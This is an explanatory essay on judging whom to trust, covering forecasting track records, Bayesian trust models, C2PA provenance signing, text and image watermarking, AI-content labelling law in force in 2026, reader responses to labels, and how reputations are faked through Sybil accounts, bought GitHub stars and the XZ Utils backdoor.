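A record is worth looking up only if past accuracy was more than luck. The best evidence that it was comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead one team, the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events. After each year the project named its best 2% superforecasters. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year. Luck alone would have kept about 2% there. Some of the later success may have come from their teammates, since the project had superforecasters work together, but skill at this kind of question clearly lasts.

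A good forecasting record seems to transfer less well to other subjects. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

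| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
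| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most. Experts also made large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematical problem until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and he had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

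Superforecasters' missed forecasts about AI support scoring by topic. People earned the title "superforecaster" on geopolitical questions, and a reader who applies it to AI is relying on general standing again. But the misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nearly all of them depended on how fast AI would improve, and a group that misjudged the speed would miss most of them together, so they amount to only a few independent tests. Todd was also reviewing some of his own forecasts. He thinks he went wrong partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would continue.

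Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median survey answers with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The same question about transfer now applies to AI forecasters. They equal or beat the best people on standard questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how far that success extends to other kinds.

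The scoring method can also affect which forecasters look good. AI Forecast Ledger marks a forecast as missed if the event had not happened by the stated date, so its list of failures includes predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Todd looks at how far off the forecasts were, and finds that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. Counting hits and misses makes forecasters who habitually predict events too early look useless, although a reader who knew the habit could have corrected for it.

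### Judging sources by agreement

Most readers have no scored outcomes to consult, so they tend to trust people who say what they already think likely. Experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* found that people rated a source as more reliable after it made claims they expected. Some philosophers have defended this as rational, and Erik Olsson has built a mathematical model of it. In his model a reader revises her belief in a claim and her trust in the source at the same time. If *b* is her belief in the claim and *t* is how often she expects the source to be right, then after the source asserts the claim her belief becomes

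(*t* × *b*) ÷ [*t* × *b* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *b*)].

A reader's trust in a source rises if she already thought the source's claim more likely true than false, and falls if she thought the opposite. Suppose two readers each expect Lind to be right 67% of the time, and Lind reports that immigration lowers support for welfare. The one who gave this a 20% chance moves to 33%, but her trust in Lind drops to 58%. The one who gave it an 80% chance moves to 89%, and his trust rises to 72%, so the two now disagree about Lind's reliability as well.

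The model does not correct for a source that is consistently wrong. A reader who starts undecided and hears the same false claim three times from one source ends up 90% sure of it, and her trust in the source rises from 67% to 75%. If her trust had stayed at 67%, she would be 89% sure. Each report made the next seem more credible, although she had no independent evidence for the claim.

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulated readers to compare this strategy with scoring sources by outcomes. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes the test and extends it to another model. Each simulated reader received ten reports from one source. The researchers varied the source's reliability from 0% to 100% and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. Readers who adjusted their trust ended up about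 as far from the truth as readers who assumed that every source is right about two thirds of the time. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019), another account of the 2018 results, reports that readers who adjusted their trust did somewhat worse than the others when the source was better than chance.

Groups of such readers can also polarise. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated communities in which everyone was trying to be accurate. They counted a community as polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure that a claim was true while another was more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Communities never polarised when members kept their trust in sources fixed and did not talk to each other. Judging sources by agreement caused some polarisation even without communication,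 and communication caused more. The two together caused more polarisation than the sum of their separate effects, and larger networks polarised more often.

The strategy has some advantages. In the 2019 simulations, communicating readers who adjusted their trust got closer to the truth at first, although those with fixed trust later overtook them when sources were right only 66% of the time. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes and colleagues, 2018) found that readers who knew how often claims of the relevant kind are true got better at judging the source, but the accuracy of their beliefs improved much less.

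These results are stronger evidence against informal judgments of reliability than against scored outcomes, but a scoring tool could have the same loop. Forethought's best guess for controversial subjects is to mark claims as contested or let users choose which sources count as correct. A user who chooses only sources she agrees with will get ratings that measure agreement with her. A language model that grades contested claims by how well they fit its existing judgments would produce ratings with the same fault for everyone who uses them.

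### Claims that are hard to score

Much of what public figures say is too vague to grade. When a minister promises that hospital waiting times will fall "soon", the claim may be false if judged after one year and true if judged after three. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings, with more weight on the likelier ones. If a grader gives the one-year reading a weight of 50% and the longer readings the rest, the minister gets half credit. This is reasonable for a single claim, but someone who is always vague could collect half credit for years without saying anything useful. Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem because the organisers write the questions themselves and ask for numbers. Nobody can make a minister answer in that form.

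Readers learn little from safe claims, even though they are easy to grade. A pundit who only backs heavy favourites can be right 95% of the time. MissedTakes therefore also scores a naive guess on the same question, for example that the favourite will win or that last season will repeat itself. On its scale of 0 to 100, the average prediction scored 61.9, 17.6 points better than the naive guess. Of the 49 pundits with at least ten graded articles, 40 beat the naive guess over their whole record. The comparison is necessary because some questions are much harder than others. Predictions about which players would make a team's roster averaged 89.6, while predictions about who would earn certain season honours averaged 0.

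A forecaster's score also depends on the naive guess it is compared with. A forecaster who copies the odds from a prediction market will easily beat "last season repeats" without knowing anything herself, like the followers in Goldman's example who repeat what their guru says. Using the market price as the baseline would show that she adds nothing, but this only works where a market exists. Forethought would also track who makes interesting claims, so that sources don't gain by becoming boring.

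People can make their record look better by deleting their mistakes. Suppose a commentator makes 20 claims, gets 12 right and deletes five of the eight that were wrong. Scoring what remains gives 12 right out of 15, or 80% instead of 60%. Forethought suggests tracking who deletes statements. A stricter remedy is to archive each claim when it appears and count deleted ones as wrong, but this would punish people for promptly withdrawing an error, which a community should want them to do.

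Some questions never resolve. HN Predictions marks only three of the 206 forecasts it lists about 2014 as unresolvable, but it had looked for measurable forecasts. Hahn and colleagues point out that scoring by outcomes works only for events that recur and that someone can observe. It suits a pregnancy test, which developers can try on many women before selling it, but not the question of whether Oswald killed Kennedy. Von Sydow and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that scoring treats the final outcome as certain, even though whoever establishes it may be unreliable. They accept that in practice a later, well-established result differs from a test whose reliability nobody knows. The difficulty hardly matters for an election, but for a war's causes, establishing the outcome can be as hard as answering the original question.

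Long-range forecasts have the same problem. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts. A forecast of human extinction can't be scored if it comes true, because nobody will be left to score it.

One proposed remedy is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock described in 2021. Graders ask two separate groups to predict each other's median answer and reward whoever comes closest. If both groups try to work out the truth, it gives them a natural point of agreement, and graders can score them without waiting for an outcome. But a mistake that both groups share will score well, and forecasters may say what they think others expect.

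Hahn and colleagues suggest falling back on indirect evidence that rests on outcomes, such as signs that have distinguished accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones in other cases. For the councillor, that means treating Lind's 14 correct predictions out of 20 as weak evidence about her work on immigration. Anyone could observe the outcomes of those predictions, but her claim that immigration caused support for welfare to fall has no such outcome. A sociologist can be good at forecasting surveys and still be wrong about why people answer them the way they do.

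## The case for certifying where content came from

A track record is useful only if the claims in it came from the person it describes. Before the councillor credits Lind with 14 correct predictions, she has to know that Lind made them, that they came before the events, and that nobody has changed their wording since. Supporters of certification therefore want to establish who or what made a text, image or dataset before asking whether it is true.

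Certifying origin makes most sense for photographs, recordings and data. A competent reader can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, but a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only because light from that street reached a camera. The same picture from an image generator would not be evidence of a flood, however closely a reader examined it. A record of origin also protects genuine material, because a politician will find it harder to dismiss a real recording as fake if the person who made it digitally signed the file.

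Origin also affects how many voices a reader should count, because ten reports by one model can appear under ten authors' names.

### How C2PA signs a file

The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports it, this happens:

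1. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second image with the same one.
2. The camera writes a manifest, a small record that travels with the file. It holds the hash and some statements about the picture, such as when and on what device the camera captured it.
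3. The camera signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce it.
4. The camera attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms whose key this is. The reader's software looks for that authority on a trust list of approved issuers.
5. If a picture editor later crops the image, the editing program adds a new manifest with a new hash and its own signature. It records the crop and keeps the camera's manifest inside the new one.

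The reader's software recomputes the latest hash and checks the signatures. If someone has altered the pixels without recording it, the hashes no longer match. The software cannot recompute the camera's original hash, though, because the reader has only the cropped picture. So the reader can confirm that the camera signed something, but must rely on the editing program's record of what changed afterwards.

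A manifest is much easier to lose than to forge. A screenshot doesn't include it, and Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that metadata can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file. The resulting file looks like one that never had a manifest.

A missing manifest is stronger evidence that an image is fake when most authentic images have one. Suppose half of the images a reader sees are fake and no fake has a valid manifest. If 5% of authentic images have one, an image without a manifest still has a 49% chance of being authentic. If 95% have one, the chance falls to about 5%. Certification could therefore become much more useful as it spreads, but a reader who distrusts unsigned pictures too early will reject many authentic ones whose makers lacked the equipment to sign them.

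### Watermarks and copied text

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, alters an image's pixels in a pattern too faint to see, and a detector can often find the pattern after compression or cropping.

SynthID watermarks text through the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of likely candidates. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to give each candidate scores that look random, then makes high-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Someone with the key can recompute the scores, which tend to be higher in watermarked text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, with and without the watermark, and found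 no meaningful difference in quality.

A simplified scheme shows why length matters. The key marks half of all tokens as favoured at each point in the text. A human writer will use favoured tokens about 50% of the time, while a watermarked model might use them 60% of the time.

| Length of text | Favoured tokens in a typical AI text | Chance that a human text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 30 | about 10% |
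| 200 tokens | 120 | about 0.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 600 | less than one in a billion |

If someone rewrites half of the words in a 200-token text, the favoured share drops to about 55%, and the evidence is about as weak as in a 50-token text. A real scheme loses more, because each score also depends on the neighbouring words. Factual answers are hard to watermark because when only one next word is right, the scheme can't favour one word over another. A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can also switch the watermark off.

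A cover letter pasted from a chat window into a web form loses its metadata, but it keeps its watermark if the letter is long enough and the applicant doesn't rewrite it.

### Signed forgeries and anonymous proofs

A valid signature shows which key signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the content is true. In 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign an image it had not taken if the user blended it in through the multiple-exposure function. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates. Even without a fault in the camera, a forger can display a fake image on a good screen and photograph the screen, and every entry in the manifest will be accurate.

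A sound argument can also come from an unidentified source. In 2011 an anonymous poster on the message board 4chan proved a lower bound on the length of a superpermutation during a discussion of how to watch a television series in every possible order. Mathematicians noticed the proof in 2018, checked it without needing a certificate of origin, and wrote it up with "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as first author.

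A signature rules out some common tricks. If a photograph has a signed date of 2019, nobody can pass it off as a picture of yesterday's flood. If a forecaster signs each forecast with a trusted timestamp, she can't later invent a past prediction or deny one she made. She can still leave her failures unpublished, unless someone else keeps the full list.

Signing could also raise the penalty for an unsound claim, since a signer can't easily deny having made it. But C2PA certificates usually identify the device or program, not the photographer. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes an untested scheme in which a creator with a verified identity deposits a bond behind a claim. A challenger must deposit the same amount, and a paid jury, which can consult provenance data, decides who loses. An unknown author, who has no reputation to lose, would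 then have money at risk. The scheme would favour people who can afford large bonds, and for a claim like Lind's the jury would face the same difficulty as the councillor.

### One account per person

One person can hold a thousand keys, so signatures alone don't show how many people are speaking. Steven Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a way to show that an account belongs to a distinct human without naming them. It would work roughly like this:

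1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The check might take place face to face.
2. The applicant's phone stores a secret that the issuer can't link to later use.
3. When a website asks, the phone supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that proves the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
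4. The phone also gives the website a pseudonym that is always the same on that site and different on every other. A second account on the same site would produce the same pseudonym, but two sites could not match their records.

The design relies on two things that Adler and colleagues thought AI systems could not do: pass for a person offline and break strong cryptography.

If a city receives 1,000 comments in favour of a new road, it could use such credentials to tell whether 1,000 people sent them or one person with a script. The credentials would not show who composed the comments, because a real person can paste in a model's text or lend out a credential. They would also be no use to an AI agent that acts openly as one, which would need a different kind of identifier.

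No scheme of this kind has become a normal part of using the internet. The best-known private attempt, World, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, issues its credential after scanning a person's irises. It had verified more than ten million people by 2025, but authorities in Spain and Kenya had ordered it to stop collecting this data. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallets must support pseudonyms, but the law does not limit each person to one pseudonym per website.

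### From a claim back to its evidence

C2PA follows a file, but most readers want to know where a claim came from. Forethought has sketched a tool for this, which it calls provenance tracing:

1. The tool splits a document into single claims and tags each one as new or borrowed, and as factual or a matter of opinion.
2. It follows the citations to their sources, then follows the citations in those sources, and estimates the links that authors left out.
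3. It rates the reliability of each link, looking for circular citations and groups of authors who cite one another, and adjusts for conflicts of interest.
4. It stores the results in public databases that other programs can use.

A reader who hovered over a sentence would then see the full chain of sources behind it. This could be useful even if every author were honest, because claims change as people repeat them. If each retelling has a 90% chance of preserving a finding accurately, the finding has a 59% chance of still being accurate after five retellings.

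Forethought suggests that a developer could start with a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it. Even this is hard to build, since AI reviewers still miss many misused citations. Rating the links is harder still, because people who disagree about a subject will disagree about which sources are reliable. Developers could publish the map of who relied on what separately from any ratings, so that both sides could at least use the same map.

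The councillor could trace a newspaper article to Lind's report, and the report to the international survey. But even if every link were sound, she would not learn that an AI agent had fitted 100 models and reported one. She could learn this from a signed log of everything the agent ran, including its instructions. But Lind could still run the agent ten times and publish only the log she liked. To prevent that, the software would have to send each log to an outside archive before Lind saw the result.

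### The rules in force in December 2026

Lawmakers have concentrated on marking what AI produces. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as amended, requires providers, who make AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect (European Commission, *Article 50*). Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

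These duties began on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that a July amendment gave makers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, so it is too early to judge how well they comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

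The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but independent experts drew up a code of practice that does. The Commission published it on 10 June (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

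Signatories must generally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark because, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, no single technique is currently enough. The news industry's standards body, IPTC (2026), says that only C2PA meets the code's requirements for the metadata. Signatories must also preserve existing marks where they can and forbid their users to remove them. IPTC says that no current technology meets all of the Act's requirements, which are to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Fact-checkers still have to try an image in each company's detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

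The rules are weakest for text. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that plain text needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark at all. This is how they would apply to the writing that employers, maintainers and the councillor have to judge:

- **A cover letter** needs no visible label, since nobody publishes it to inform the public. The AI company has to watermark it if it is long enough. But because text detection is less reliable, the code lets companies restrict their detectors for now to verified experts such as authorities, researchers and journalists. An employer may have no way to look for the mark.
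- **A pull request** largely escapes, because the Commission's guidelines leave source code outside the marking duty.
- **Lind's report** would need a visible label if she published it professionally for the public, unless someone with relevant knowledge had reviewed its substance and a person or organisation held editorial responsibility. Checking the spelling doesn't count as review.

Under the exemption for reviewed text, an organisation that takes responsibility for what it publishes does not have to tell readers that a machine wrote it.

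China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, also require both visible labels and hidden metadata, and they place more duties on online platforms. A platform must check uploads for the metadata and tell viewers that an item is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so, depending on what it finds. California's AI Transparency Act, which covers images, video and audio but not text, requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden marks, offer users a visible label and provide a free detector. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027 and camera makers from 2028.

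### How readers respond to labels

Laws like these depend on readers using the information well. Readers might instead reject accurate work because it is labeled as AI-generated, or accept poor work because the label names a human, much as reviewers can think better of a paper with a famous author's name on it.

*Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 experiment with 505 Americans. Each participant read 32 comments on news stories and rated how logical each one was from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Different groups saw the same comments under different labels, though people had written all of them with AI assistance.

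| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label, so the AI label did not lower the ratings of good reasoning. Readers made mistakes when the label put a human first, rating bad arguments nearly as high as sound ones. Readers who saw either of those two labels also spent about three minutes less on the task. The labels barely changed how three language models rated the same comments.

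All the participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, so the group without labels was probably more alert than ordinary readers. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any scheme that certifies human authorship, because a "verified human" badge could make readers less wary of the people most likely to want one.

Labels have less effect on policy opinions. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on policy questions. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Almost everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. This is reasonable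 if people respond to the content of an argument, but it means a label will not protect them from a misleading argument.

AI-assisted text without a label can gain trust for reasons unrelated to its author. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit. They edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know AI was involved found the AI-assisted paragraphs much more informative and their writers more confident and better educated. The people whose own writing seemed least confident gained the most.

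The researchers then gave 802 new readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs. Readers could pass any part of the money to the paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some. They gave 1.56 pence more when AI had helped write the paragraph. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs also moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. The AI version was no more persuasive than the writer's own paragraph when it had barely changed how the writer came across, but it moved opinions 2.87 points further when it had changed that impression a lot.

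Some of the extra trust may be fair, since many writers said the AI had expressed their opinion better than they had. But using a tool did not make the writers more trustworthy, so much of it looks unearned. The EU code would do little here, because the researchers had asked the models for 100 to 150 words, and most paragraphs of that length fall below 200 tokens and so would carry no watermark.

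An alternative is to show readers the evidence for a text's claims, whoever wrote it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were invented, including one about silk-making under a fictional Hua Dynasty.

| What readers saw | Average rating of true summaries | Average rating of fabricated summaries |
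|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| A "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| A panel showing how many claims had support | 8.08 | 3.93 |

The conditions covered different topics, which may explain part of the gap. The fabricated summary with a panel, for instance, was always about matcha. The panel was also always correct because the researchers set it by hand.

When they built a working version and ran it on 200 AI-written answers, it scored a true answer above a false one only about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many web pages repeat popular misconceptions, and the program counted those pages as support. It also weighted each page by its website's reputation, giving 1.0 to government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news organisations, 0.1 to sites such as Reddit and 0.5 to most others. Zhang and colleagues found that a forger could exploit these weights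 by imitating a trusted web address.

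## How reputations are faked and what it costs

Some forgers imitate a trusted web address to borrow a reputation that somebody else earned. Others buy a reputation or build a false one. People who trust the source instead of the argument assume that faking a reputation costs much more than writing a persuasive text, which now costs almost nothing. That is a poor assumption for star counts and ratings, which anyone can buy. It is safer for long histories of useful work, which used to take years to build, but AI agents have begun to produce something similar in days.

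### One person with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one person runs many identities to fake support or standing. John Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a community can do little about this when no authority checks who its members are. His proof concerns computer networks, but the argument also applies to any forum where members know each other only as accounts.

Without an authority, members can test newcomers themselves or rely on other accounts to vouch for them. A useful test has to require something one person can't do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. If an attacker has 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member, he can pass as 1,000 people, since any harder test would exclude that member. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, because otherwise an attacker could keep retaking it to add identities.

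Ghostty asks newcomers for a written explanation, but that no longer works as this kind of test because one person with a language model can produce a thousand of them.

Vouching has a similar weakness. Suppose a forum admits anyone whom three members vouch for. Once an attacker controls three accounts, he can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. If members don't coordinate their tests of newcomers, even an attacker who starts alone can get 100 accounts in a forum with 300 honest members, by approaching each group of three under a different name. To be safe, the forum must require more vouchers than it has dishonest accounts, and in a large community few honest newcomers could find that many.

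### Stars and reviews for sale

GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, lets users star a project as praise or as a bookmark. Developers look at star counts when they choose software, and some investors use them to judge start-ups. Merchants sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns that sellers can hardly avoid. One is an account that stars a single project and then becomes inactive. The other is a group of 50 or more accounts that together give at least ten projects 25 or more stars each within 30 days.

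The search flagged about six million stars. Sellers also star famous projects to make their accounts look normal, so the researchers kept only projects where fake stars were a majority of the stars gained in at least one month and more than a tenth of the project's total. That left 18,617 projects. In July 2024, the worst month, these made up 16.66% of all projects that gained at least 50 stars.

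The researchers can't prove that any particular star is fake. But when they checked, 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Their method also found 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed.

Most buyers got little lasting benefit. Only 78 of the flagged projects appeared in an archive of GitHub's Trending page, though the archive covers just five programming languages. Bought stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability, but that is long enough for a criminal. About 84% of the flagged projects were active for under ten days, and most of the deleted ones were named as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. One malicious project that was still online had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect, and its code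 stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

Bought product reviews are harder to detect, because real customers write them after real purchases. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded them after a five-star review appeared. Ratings rose while sellers were buying reviews and fell after they stopped, when more customers left one-star reviews. Certifying the reviewers' identities would not have exposed the trade.

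A seller can also pay to keep a bad review from appearing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention an eBay buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than the purchase price and a request not to post a negative comment.

### Ratings that rise without any fraud

Ratings can lose their meaning even when nobody cheats. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied this in an online labour market and called it reputation inflation. Employers know that a low rating hurts a worker, so they hesitate to give one. As the average rises, ratings that used to be ordinary start to hurt workers too, and employers feel pressure to give even higher ones.

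Suppose 70% of workers are good. At first, 80% of the good workers and 20% of the others get five stars, so a five-star worker has a 90% chance of being good. After years of rating inflation, 98% of the good workers and 85% of the others get five stars, and the chance falls to 73%, barely above the 70% for a worker picked at random. Polished writing lost its value as a signal in the same way. A rating below five stars is still informative, but few workers have one.

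Economists have looked for ways to reward honest ratings when nobody can observe the truth. One is peer prediction, which Loiseau (2016) explains in the lecture slides *Network Economics*. In the example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and buyers are satisfied 85% of the time with a good one and 45% of the time with a poor one. A satisfied buyer should therefore expect a 71% chance that another buyer is satisfied, and a disappointed buyer should expect a 54% chance. The system converts each rating into the matching forecast of another buyer's rating and pays for that forecast using a proper scoring rule. If the other buyers are honest, each buyer expects to earn the most by being honest too.

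If all the other buyers always report satisfaction, each buyer earns the most by doing the same. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely than honest reporting. But rating inflation already leads to it, and buyers who want to be kind would report satisfaction even without payment.

### Papers, citations and the sources chatbots use

Scientists build reputations through publications and citations, and both can be bought. A paper mill is a business that produces papers, often fabricated, and sells authorship of them. Reese Richardson and colleagues reported in 2025 that suspected paper-mill output was growing much faster than legitimate science. They also found editors and authors who had cooperated to publish papers that journals later retracted. Language models make the writing almost free, so the mill's remaining cost is getting the paper accepted. Authors or journals can also trade citations,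 citing each other whether or not the work is relevant.

Readers who ask a chatbot rely on its choice of sources, so publishers now have a reason to tailor their pages to chatbots. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, wanted to record what ChatGPT cites before this practice became widespread. On 11 January 2026 they asked it 100 common health questions, requested links, and classified the 615 sources it gave. Established institutions such as hospitals, governments and journals supplied 75.7% of the sources, and ten organisations supplied more than half.

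ChatGPT's citations correlated more with the institution behind a page than with visible signs that someone had checked it. About 65% of the cited pages named no author, and 70% had no statement that a medical expert had reviewed them. A new site would apparently struggle to get cited. But Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, was the most cited source, at 10.7%, and nearly a quarter of the sources were commercial health sites or the websites of individual practices. Jacques and colleagues did not test whether anyone could manipulate which sources ChatGPT cites.

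### Why counting every account alike fails

Star counts, citation counts and average ratings are symmetric measures, meaning that each account's score depends only on its place in the pattern of who endorses whom. If two accounts swapped names, they would swap scores. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, is a subtler example. It gives a page a high score if high-scoring pages link to it, and a link from an obscure page adds little.

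In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman, the co-author of the paper on pseudonyms, proved that no symmetric measure can stop a person from using Sybils to climb the ranking. The proof fits in four steps:

1. In a forum of 100 accounts, Olga ranks first and Max ranks last.
2. Max creates 100 new accounts, one double for each member. Wherever one member endorses another, he has the first one's double endorse the second one's double.
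3. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric measure can't distinguish them, so Olga's double gets exactly Olga's score.
4. Max controls Olga's double, so he now has an account level with the top of the forum.

The result does not depend on the formula, so a cleverer formula would not help. Loiseau states a stronger version, which holds even if the attacker may add only one extra account.

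Measuring trust outward from accounts the reader already knows can separate real members from their doubles, because the known accounts endorse only the real members. One way to do this, the max-flow method, treats each endorsement as a pipe of a certain width and calculates how much could flow from the reader to a given account. If the endorsements that Max has from real members add up to 2, none of his accounts can score above 2, no matter how many he makes or how strongly they endorse one another.

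Max can still improve his ranking by withdrawing his trust in another member. Suppose the reader trusts Max with a weight of 3 and Olga with 1, and Max trusts Olga with 3. Olga scores 4 and Max scores 3. If Max withdraws his endorsement, Olga drops to 1 and he overtakes her. Loiseau therefore says that max-flow protects scores but not rankings. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say it protects both, but the example supports Loiseau's view if the attacker is free to change whom he endorses. PathRank, which uses only the shortest chain of trust from the reader, protects both, because anyone whose shortest chain runs through Max already ranks below him.

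Stannat and colleagues raise a more practical problem, the combined gain from all the fake accounts. If each of Max's 1,000 accounts can score 2, a community that adds up scores gives him a weight of 2,000. It can prevent this by making the accounts share a single limit of 2. In a version of PageRank that starts from a known account, an attacker can still gain by adding one fake account and linking it to their own with very heavy links in both directions, like two authors who cite hardly anyone except each other.

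*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do and lets groups with incompatible tastes use it at the same time. The per-user limit protects a community only if the community can also limit how many accounts one person controls.

All of these methods make an attacker's influence depend on how much trust real members give him. Creating more accounts no longer helps much, so he has to earn that trust or appear to have earned it.

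### XZ Utils

An attacker who called himself Jia Tan, username JiaT75, spent two years contributing a large amount of legitimate work to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In February 2024, according to SANS Institute's *Beneath the Mask* (2025), he approved his own release, which contained a well-disguised backdoor aimed at the program that handles remote logins to Linux machines.

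Sybils seem to have helped him. Accounts with almost no other history had written to the project's overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, complaining about slow progress and urging him to share control. Many people who later studied the messages suspect that the same group ran these accounts. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the backdoor before it had spread beyond a few mostly experimental versions of Linux.

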